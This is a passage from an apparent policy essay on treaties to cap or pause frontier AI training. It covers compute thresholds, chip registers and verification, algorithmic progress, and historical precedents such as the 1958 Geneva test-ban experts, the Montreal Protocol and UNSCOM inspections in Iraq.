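The compute of the largest model yet trained is a more promising candidate, because it is unique. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The exact figure is harder to establish, because developers often do not publish their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The record would also probably change during the negotiations, since compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A company that expected a cap at the record would have good reason to start a bigger run before the signing.

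The governments could instead halt at the status quo, keeping their existing models and training no new frontier models. This has the all-or-nothing quality of Schelling's "no gas", but gas is easy to tell from other weapons, while frontier training differs from ordinary training only in degree. A ban on all training would stand out most, but it would stop a great deal of harmless work, such as the training done by hospitals and carmakers. The governments would therefore still need a number to define what they had halted, although any number well below the frontier might work.

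### Who gains from a high or low cap

Suppose the leading country used 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train its largest model and the follower used 5 × 10^25, and that both may keep using their models. A cap of 10^24 preserves the eightfold gap, because neither country can train anything close to what it already has. Under a cap of 10^26, the follower can double the compute of its largest model and narrow the gap to fourfold. Under a cap of 4 × 10^26, the follower can catch up, while the leader can only train more models of the same size.

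Among possible caps, the leader should therefore prefer a low one and the follower a high one. But compared with no agreement, any cap near or below the frontier makes the leader give up larger training runs and protects the follower from falling further behind. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

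The same cap for both countries would also favor the one with more chips, because it limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs. The Washington Naval Treaty similarly limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. The country with more chips could train many more models at the permitted size and use them to try out improvements.

### From chips to operations

Two rival governments would want an independent technical means of checking reported compute, but the existing laws offer little help. Ansari points out that these laws rely on developers to report their own compute, and that neither the European Union nor the United States has established such a means of checking the reports.

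Inspectors can't observe floating-point operations by satellite, so they have to estimate the total from the chips and how long they ran. According to the draft by Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips running at half their top speed in an eight-bit number format would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times as large, so it would take 1,600 such chips the same 7.3 days. The table extends this calculation to the other caps, assuming that larger clusters are just as efficient.

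| Limit in FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in 7.3 days | Time that 10,000 H100s would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 16 | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | 1,600 | 28 hours |
| 10^25 | 16,000 | 12 days |
| 10^26 | 160,000 | 117 days |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country used its declared chips as it claimed, and that it is not using undeclared chips for something else.

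Both tasks start with a register of chips. Under the draft agreement, each country would list the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

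New chips would be fairly easy to add to the register because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Existing chips are harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of them, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 1,600 chips would be about a sixth of that size. It could break a 10^24 cap every week,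 but would need two years to break a 10^26 cap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as a cap falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Governments could start immediately, given enough political will.

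A count of chips shows how much training a country could have done, but not how much it did. To find that out, inspectors could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre records what its chips do, and inspectors rerun some of that work on computers that both governments trust. If the results match, they accept the record. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

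The lower the cap, the more complete these records must be. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the draft's assumed speed, a 10^24 run takes about 281,000 of them, or 1.3 percent, so to rule one out the owner would have to account for nearly 99 percent of the chips' time. A 10^26 run takes about 28 million chip-hours. For a cap that high, counting the chips would be enough to establish that the site could not have completed a prohibited run in that time, unless it was working with other sites.

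### Counting chips and counting operations

A treaty can limit chips by number, as it can limit missile launchers. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them without seeing any code. But a chip used to answer customers' questions looks exactly like one used to train a new model, so a treaty that limited only chips would either allow prohibited training or restrict the existing services that the draft is meant to preserve.

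A limit on operations is more closely tied to what makes models capable, but inspectors need much more access to verify it. For each run above 10^22 FLOP, the draft would have developers show the technical body all their training code and give it supervised access to all their data. The parties also have to agree on how to count operations. An H100 can do roughly twice as many eight-bit operations a second as sixteen-bit ones, and the draft counts either the operations in the format used or their sixteen-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. People disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training as well as initial training.

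Automatic counters could eventually reduce the need for access. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Ansari regards these as weak evidence when the owner is hostile, because the manufacturer designed them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Power meters and billing records are available now, but a power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

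Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about combining methods. They describe six partly independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The three technical layers could probably be circumvented until engineers had done much more work on them. Baker and colleagues also caution that proving a developer stayed under a compute limit would not prove that the limit achieved its purpose.

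The draft uses both kinds of limit. It limits clusters outside declared facilities to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and it limits operations inside those facilities. Its weak point is distributed training, in which chips at different sites work on one model. A hundred legal clusters of 16 chips would together contain the 1,600 needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a week. The draft forbids networking clusters in this way, and ordinary internet connections would slow the training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that better techniques could make such training practical, and that governments might then have to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitor even smaller ones.

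### A fixed cap and better algorithms

The main objection to any fixed cap is that the same amount of compute produces a better model each year, because developers improve their algorithms and data. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore allow increasingly capable models even if everybody obeyed it.

Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, so each year a developer needs a third of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of about twofold to sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows what different rates would mean for the draft's limits if they applied equally to models of every size.

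| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP achieves what 10^26 did at signing | Time until one H100 can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 8 months |

The disagreement is partly because progress is hard to measure. One method is to find later models that match an earlier frontier model with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its main estimate. The result depends on how researchers measure capability and which models they can compare.

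Progress might also slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from older neural networks to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both helped large training runs more than small ones, so some of the progress that researchers had credited to new ideas may have come from the growth of training runs, which a cap would stop. This is a good reason to doubt the fastest projections, but the study covers only the initial training of language models. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time for each answer, which a training cap does not limit.

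### Limits on research

One reply to the objection is to restrict research that makes training more efficient, as the draft would do. The draft would also let developers use only approved techniques in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. If algorithms did not improve, training with 10^24 FLOP would continue to produce roughly the same capabilities as when the governments signed.

Research is much harder to monitor than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, including whistleblower rewards, automated code reviews and sting operations, but some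 are not ready to use.

Other facts make the task easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He calls this guess speculative. If AI systems come to do most of the research, limits on human researchers will matter less.

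The limits on research also require the kind of judgment that a numerical cap was supposed to avoid. The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and a division of its technical body would decide which research qualifies. Two governments could therefore agree on a cap of 10^24 and still depend on experts to keep it meaningful.

### Revising the number

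The other reply is to revise the cap regularly. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think compute thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months.

Governments would first have to agree on whether to raise or lower the number. A safety cap has to fall as algorithms improve, but a reporting threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 for this reason. A government that wanted a looser cap could point to such an increase as a precedent.

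Each revision also reopens negotiations over the cap. At a threefold annual rate of progress, the first annual cut would lower the cap from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23, which is not a round number and has no obvious advantage over 4 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^23. The governments could wait about two years and then move to 10^23, but by then developers working under the old cap could train models that would originally have needed ten times as much compute.

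By the time of a revision, each government would also know more about what it stood to lose. A government whose researchers had found better ways to use 10^24 FLOP would have reason to keep the cap where it was. Those methods might be the evidence for lowering the cap, but the government would want to keep them secret. A lower cap would also mean inspecting smaller clusters, perhaps including some that a military had kept out of the register. Since the draft lets either government block a permanent change, the one that preferred the old number could refuse to agree.

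The two governments could avoid repeated negotiations by including a schedule in the original treaty that lowers the cap by a fixed factor each year. They would then have to agree on the factor. Published estimates range from twofold to sixtyfold, so a government that proposed threefold would have trouble explaining why its rival should not hold out for twofold or sixfold.

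## Accusations of bias and the use of expert bodies

Suppose six years into a pause, scientists from the country that is behind in AI report that it is still too early to resume training. The rival government can't sit in on their private discussions, so it may well suspect a delaying tactic even if the scientists are honest.

According to the argument for a numeric test, a number avoids this problem because neither government would have to rely on the other's judgment.

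### What an interested adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't and would prefer a somewhat different decision. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it. In the model, the adviser in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The further apart the two parties' interests are, the less the decision-maker can learn.

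A numerical example shows why. Suppose that the highest safe cap lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that only government A's scientist knows where. Government B will set the cap and wants it at the highest safe level. Government A gains from delay and wants the cap 10 points lower. Each government's loss is the square of the distance between the actual cap and the one it wants.

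B can't believe exact figures, because if it did, A's scientist would report 70 when they knew the safe level was 80. But B can believe a statement that the level is above or below 70. It then sets the cap at the middle of the reported range, which is 85 for "above" and 35 for "below". If the true level is exactly 70, A wants a cap of 60, which is equally far from both. At levels above 70 A prefers the higher cap, and at levels below 70 it prefers the lower one, so its scientist has no reason to lie.

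If A wanted the cap only 1 point lower than B did, its scientist could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. With a gap of 5 points, the maximum would be three. With a gap of 25 points or more, B learns nothing and sets the cap at 50 whatever the scientist says. That can hurt both governments. If the safe level were 30, both would prefer a cap of 30 to one of 50, but B would have no reason to believe the warning.

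Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that ranges of this kind can arise, but confirms the theorem. At the extremes, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), an adviser can reveal everything when interests coincide and nothing useful when they are completely opposed. Schelling had already noticed this contrast in 1960.

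The model is too pessimistic about scientists who can show their evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this model with ones in which the decision-maker can verify claims, so an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. Real experts are usually between the two. A scientist can hand over the records of a failed safety test, but can't easily prove that no other records exist.

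Advice is also more believable when it goes against the adviser's interests. If scientists from a country that benefits from the pause say that it can end, the other government has little reason to suspect them of stalling. This favors panels that include experts from both sides, since a finding they all sign should persuade each government more than one by the other's experts alone.

### Why distrusted officials adopt rules

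In *Trust in Numbers* (Princeton University Press, 1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that distrust of officials often leads them to turn to quantitative rules. The rules protect officials from the charge that they chose the answer they wanted, even if the rules are no more accurate than the officials' own judgment.

In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) illustrated this with income tax. A government could let a body of experts decide what each citizen ought to pay, and he conceded that they might do better than the tax code. But their decisions would differ from place to place, and citizens would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power. Governments therefore write detailed rules. Taxpayers' accountants look for loopholes, and the tax authorities respond with more rules.

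Company accounting in the United States followed a similar course. In the 1920s and 1930s, some leading accountants argued that published figures could mislead investors and that the public should rely on professional judgment instead. They largely lost because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories.

Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. Its engineers had long relied on their own judgment and on political negotiation. A 1936 law required them to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competing with public dams and canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's figures. The engineers had to explain how they had estimated future freight and what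 interest rates they had assumed. The opponents seldom stopped a project, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend decisions based on discretion.

Twenty-five years after the book, Porter wrote in an essay also called *Trust in Numbers* that the engineers had adopted this kind of accounting reluctantly. Once they had presented their decisions as the result of calculation, opponents could hold them to that standard in hearings and court. He described the history as one of "ineluctable distrust" more than of faith in numbers.

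This supports the claim that numbers help against accusations of bias, but not that a numeric test would be a better guide to safety than a panel. Two governments might knowingly choose a cruder test because each could defend it against the other. Porter's evidence also comes mainly from institutions within one country, where courts, regulators or legislators can force everybody to use the same rule, while rival governments have no such authority above them.

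### Bargaining over the measure

Parties can influence a numeric test before any measurement takes place. They have to choose what to measure, how to measure it, which value to require and which cases to exempt, and each choice may favour one of them.

A dispute between two American agencies shows how much the method of measurement can matter. In the late 1930s, the Army Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the Corps would build the dam if most of its benefits came from flood control, and the Bureau would build it if most came from irrigation. But the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau. According to Porter, the open fighting lasted more than a decade. The experience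 convinced officials that they needed uniform methods, which they developed under the supervision of the government's budget office.

Defenders of a numeric test can reply that two governments would have this argument only once, while drafting the treaty, before either knew which side a later reading would favour.

The nuclear test-ban talks provide some support for this reply. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests that produced seismic waves of magnitude 4.75 or more. The Soviet Union accepted that threshold in March, although the two governments still disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. American experts thought 4.75 corresponded to an explosion of about 20 kilotons. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that it actually corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at the main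 site the Soviet Union later developed. The limit would therefore have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American ones. The two governments didn't argue about this difference because neither knew how large it was.

The same example suggests that such ignorance may not last. If the treaty had come into force, the Soviet Union would have discovered the difference within a few years and would have had good reason to demand a new threshold. The bargaining experiments described earlier also showed that people don't necessarily agree more easily when they are unsure who will gain.

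Negotiators also often know more than the reply assumes. The two agencies on the Kings River each knew which method favoured it. Before signing a treaty with a shutdown test, a government could try the proposed orders on its existing models and see how far the models were from passing. It would not know how future models would score, but it would have a good idea of whether to ask for an easier test.

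The bargaining can also happen more than once. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. At a special meeting in March 2004, the parties let the United States use about 35 percent of its 1991 level in 2005. Governments continued to negotiate exemptions to the zero limit for years.

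The reply therefore holds only for facts that are still unknown at signing and that the parties do not revisit later. A numeric test would give governments fewer occasions to accuse each other of bias, and it would shift many of the remaining ones to a time when governments have less to lose by walking away.

### Reports that create a focal point

Schelling's own account weakens the claim that rivals need a number. He observed that mediators often have the power to bring about an agreement and even to determine its terms. He thought the parties seem to accept a mediator's proposal more out of resignation than because they find it fair. He believed that fact-finding reports could work the same way, less through their facts than through "the creation of a specific suggestion" where the parties had none.

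By this reasoning, a panel's verdict could coordinate two governments even if neither thought the panel entirely neutral. The verdict would be either "training may resume" or "training may not resume", whereas a figure such as 9,990 shutdown orders has close alternatives, such as 9,989 or 9,991. Once the panel had announced that training may resume, each government could expect the other to treat resuming as the obvious next step.

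But the verdict could serve as a focal point only if it were the only suggestion available. A panel that divided along national lines would give each government an expert report to cite. Schelling also thought that when an obvious outcome exists, much of the bargaining skill goes into framing the problem beforehand. In his example, a committee dividing costs is already constrained by whether its instructions call them "dues" or "taxes". Similarly, a panel asked whether resumption is "safe" would start from a different presumption than one asked whether the pause is "still necessary". Governments would therefore bargain early over a panel's instructions, as they would over a numerical threshold.

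### The Geneva experts of 1958 and 1959

In the summer of 1958, rival governments made a serious attempt to settle a dispute through experts. Before diplomats negotiated a ban on nuclear tests, President Eisenhower wanted scientists to establish whether it could be monitored. Khrushchev at first objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed to the plan in May.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Each government chose its own scientists, with four countries on each side. Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the three American delegates were an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a chairman regarded as neutral. The experts were to report how a control system could detect secret tests, but had no power to decide whether the ban should go ahead.

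The hardest question was how many monitoring posts the world would need. Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110. American physicists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify 90 percent of underground events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts, which would identify the same percentage of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal. As in Schelling's account, a specific suggestion from somebody between the two main rivals ended the search for a number.

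Even this technical agreement required political concessions. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account from inside American intelligence, describes how the Soviet delegation resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, apparently because it feared spying. It delayed for several weeks, probably while waiting for instructions from Moscow, and then agreed. But the experts left open who would decide when to inspect a suspicious site. Western delegates wanted an inspection after every unidentified suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

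New evidence soon cast doubt on the agreement. When the experts met, they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test in 1957. The United States carried out several more in October 1958, and the seismic signals were only about 60 percent as strong as scientists had expected from the earlier test. American seismologists concluded that the Geneva report's findings about five-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton ones.

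US officials discussed the problem at the end of December. The US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that Ambassador James Wadsworth, who led the American negotiators, thought the Soviet delegation would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, warned that publishing the data before showing them to the Soviet side would cast doubt on American motives. The officials decided to present the data privately on 5 January 1959 and announce them the next day.

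The Soviet government refused to consider the data for most of the year. In December 1959, The Harvard Crimson (1959) reported that the Soviets had called the data an attempt to sabotage the conference. The newspaper added that the way the United States had released the data appeared to be "deliberately misleading".

Even a Soviet official who had read the record of the December meeting would have had trouble deciding whether the American "not yet" was honest or strategic, since a government can have both motives at once. The American officials at the meeting treated the new measurements as a genuine problem. But they also discussed a proposal to ban only atmospheric tests at first, which came from the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made the country's nuclear weapons. The data were convenient for people who had wanted to keep testing all along.

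In November 1959 the Soviet Union finally sent scientists to examine the data with American and British colleagues. They disagreed about which readings to use. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where he thought readings were unreliable. The Americans insisted on using all the data. From measurements of the same five explosions, the two sides derived different formulas for the magnitude of an underground test with a yield of Y kilotons:

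American: magnitude = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: magnitude = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, but for a one-kiloton explosion they give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The difference mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet scientists estimated 3,000, which would have made a ban much easier to monitor.

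Barth found that every scientist's position on the disputed points matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He found no evidence that the US government had told its scientists to disagree, or that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The meetings ended without a joint statement. The report had one annex of agreed recommendations and three more in which the Soviet, British and American delegations set out their own views.

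Later evidence showed that each side had made mistakes that suited its government, apparently without anybody lying. According to Richards and Zavales, a US Air Force seismologist told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. The true number was approximately zero. A Soviet scientist had suggested that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might strengthen its seismic signal, but experiments in 1960 supported the American view that a cavity would muffle it.

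This history raises problems for both kinds of resumption test. The experts failed to agree on how to turn readings into numbers, so a treaty that required "90 percent identification at five kilotons" would have led to the same argument.

### Seismologists and ozone panels

A later group of seismologists was more successful. In March 1976 Sweden submitted papers on monitoring a test ban to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that several other delegations supported the idea, and in July the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts. According to *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, the group began before the political negotiations on the treaty and worked for 20 years.

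Governments appointed the members, who included Soviet and American seismologists. Their task was to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system", and they reported to the conference but made no decisions for it. They designed a network and ran trials in which many countries exchanged seismic data, to find problems before a treaty depended on the results. In a letter to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), their Swedish chairman, Ola Dahlman, said the group had adopted its third report unanimously, at a time when relations between Washington and Moscow were very poor.

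The test-ban treaty of 1996 provided for a network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. The total of 170 matched the top of the range that the experts had recommended for land-based posts in 1958, though instruments had improved enormously since then. Under the treaty, an international centre collects and analyses the data, but each government makes the final judgment about whether an event was a nuclear explosion, so no government has to accept an accusation from the centre itself.

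VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* describes how Brazil and Norway later used the group as a model for a body they proposed within the United Nations. The proposal's sponsors stressed that the body's work would be neither a substitute for disarmament nor a precondition for it.

The Montreal Protocol's expert panels came closer to making decisions. The parties must reassess the treaty's controls at least every four years, using reports from panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. Governments nominate many of the experts, who are supposed to serve as individuals. Some have worked for companies that made or used the restricted chemicals, which gave the panels practical knowledge but also exposed them to suspicions of bias.

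When a government requests an exemption for a banned chemical, the technology panel recommends whether to grant it and how much of the chemical to allow, and the parties decide. In 1992 the parties agreed on criteria for an "essential" use, none of them numerical. The use must be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and there must be no acceptable alternative that is technically and economically feasible.

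In 1993 the panel concluded that nobody needed to produce new halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, for essential purposes in 1994, because existing stocks could be recycled. The parties agreed. They also allowed some countries to use CFCs in asthma inhalers for well over a decade after production for most other purposes had to stop.

These exemptions are the best evidence here that governments can accept expert judgment about a qualitative standard. But each request covered a limited quantity of a chemical for a particular purpose, usually for a year or two, so the parties could correct a bad decision fairly soon. The countries were commercial competitors, and some were also military rivals, but a few extra tonnes of inhaler propellant did not threaten anyone's security.

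### Blame for chemical attacks in Syria

Governments were much less willing to accept experts' findings about chemical attacks in Syria. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used them. The mission had no mandate to determine who was responsible.

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint UN and OPCW body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The UN Secretary-General appointed its three leaders. Russia, Syria's ally, voted for the body and agreed to extend it in 2016, even though by then it had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and disputed findings were accumulating. In October 2017 Russia vetoed another extension, two days before the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a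 sarin attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend it in November.

Russia complained that the investigators had not visited the town and had relied on samples and witnesses from areas held by the Syrian government's opponents. The town was too dangerous to visit, and working at a distance did make the evidence harder to check. But Russia also had an obvious interest in protecting its ally, so other governments could not be sure its objections were honest, just as Russia could not be sure about the investigators.

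In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers. Russia voted against, arguing that assigning blame went beyond the treaty and encroached on the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The OPCW's Director-General set up an investigation team, which in 2020 held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. Russia rejected the findings. The team could not punish anyone, but in April 2021 the members cited its work when they voted to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

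### Experts who advised and governments that decided

The groups that rivals worked with most successfully had members from both sides, or at least let both sides nominate members. In Syria, by contrast, international officials chose the investigators, and from 2018 a majority imposed the investigators' mandate over Russia's objections. But Russia had voted to create the first investigative body, so a say in creating a body was clearly not enough to secure a country's cooperation.

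The expert bodies also faced different questions. The seismologists had to say how well a network would work, and the ozone panel had to say whether a substitute existed. Critics could check these answers by rerunning the calculations or trying the substitute. The Syrian investigators had to reconstruct a past crime from evidence that few outsiders could examine, and an adverse finding would condemn a particular government.

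Governments also kept the final decision in both the test-ban talks and the ozone treaty. The Soviet Union did not need to accept the new American data in 1959, and the ozone treaty's parties could have refused every exemption that the panel recommended. This makes it hard to tell how much the governments trusted the experts, because a government risks little by welcoming a report that it is free to ignore.

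A panel with the power to end an AI pause would have more authority than any of these groups and a less technical question to answer. Richards and Zavales argue that disputes about test bans arose partly because governments asked scientists whether a monitoring system was good enough, which is ultimately a political question. Scientists could estimate the chance that a system would miss a five-kiloton explosion, but their expertise could not settle how large a chance a country should accept. Similarly, AI researchers might agree that resuming training carried a 2 percent risk of disaster and still have no scientific way to decide whether that was safe enough.

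## Past attempts to lift restrictions by date, formula or expert finding

Governments have much more practice at setting limits than at lifting them on the grounds that a danger has passed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys the termination clauses of major arms control and environmental treaties, including START I, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of the clauses contained specific criteria for ending a treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly cover how long a treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied government can leave.

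START I was to last 15 years, with possible five-year extensions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but either country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed time or make it permanent, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

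The lack of criteria for success is unsurprising in some of these treaties. Governments that banned biological weapons, for example, meant the ban to be permanent. But most proposals for limiting AI development assume that the limits will eventually end, so their drafters need better precedents.

Three measures outside Finke's survey restricted something valuable and included a test for lifting the restriction: the UN embargo on Iraq after 1991, the sanctions on Iran after 2015 and the moratorium on commercial whaling. In the first two, governments restricted a country they distrusted, whereas an AI pause would restrict both governments and require both to agree to resume.

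### Iraq and the UN inspectors

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it. Once an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out, *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms for ending the embargo. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres.

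The embargo's ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a plan for compensating Iraq's victims and there was "Council agreement" that Iraq had completed the disarmament tasks. The ban on selling to Iraq had a much vaguer test. The Council would review it every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". Inspectors would report on Iraq's weapons, but their findings could not lift either ban.

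The Council expected quick results. It gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons and, after the Council had approved a plan, 45 days to hand them over, but the inspections went on for more than seven years.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with its other banned weapons programmes. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, described its work in the Arms Control Today interview *Shifting Priorities* (2000). Some inspectors made routine visits to known factories, where they checked machines against a list, traced raw materials and asked about engineers who had disappeared. These visits caused little trouble, but the confrontations came when inspectors searched places that Iraq had not declared.

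UNSCOM had to establish that Iraq had no banned weapons left, which is harder than confirming that some exist. Iraq added to the difficulty by secretly destroying many weapons in 1991 and keeping poor records of what it had destroyed. Until 1995, it also denied having produced biological weapons.

Iraq and some permanent members of the Council wanted a precise list of the remaining tasks. Ekeus resisted because inspectors kept discovering new facts, and nobody could know at the start where an investigation would lead. He had a good case, since a list based on Iraq's 1991 declarations would have left out biological weapons. But without a list, Iraq could not tell how much more it had to do.

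In March 1997 the United States gave Iraq even less reason to cooperate. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright (1997) rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq also had to prove its "peaceful intentions" by complying with every relevant Council resolution, and she thought Saddam Hussein's intentions would never be peaceful.

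Iraq protested the next day. Its *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* quoted the terms for lifting the ban on Iraqi exports, which mentioned disarmament but not intentions. Iraq was right about that ban, but Albright had a stronger case on sales to Iraq, because the test for those covered "all relevant resolutions".

The legal argument made little practical difference, because ending the embargo required the Council's agreement and the United States could veto it. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995) had already called this power a "reverse veto", which lets one permanent member keep an earlier Council action in force after the others want to end it. Each permanent member could therefore decide for itself what Iraq had to do to get the embargo lifted.

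### The spying charges and the second inspection body

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported evidence that this was partly true. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999), the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between Iraqi security services. It did so at UNSCOM's request, to find hidden weapons.

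American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts of the messages about weapons and kept the rest. The same services guarded Saddam Hussein, and the newspapers reported that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

A second charge was more serious but less well established. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment and used them to listen to Iraqi commanders, without UNSCOM's knowledge and for purposes unrelated to its work (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). According to the CBS News report *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

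UNSCOM relied on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence, so even honest inspectors could have helped one government gather military secrets. An AI panel that borrowed experts and testing equipment from the leading AI country would be suspected of the same thing.

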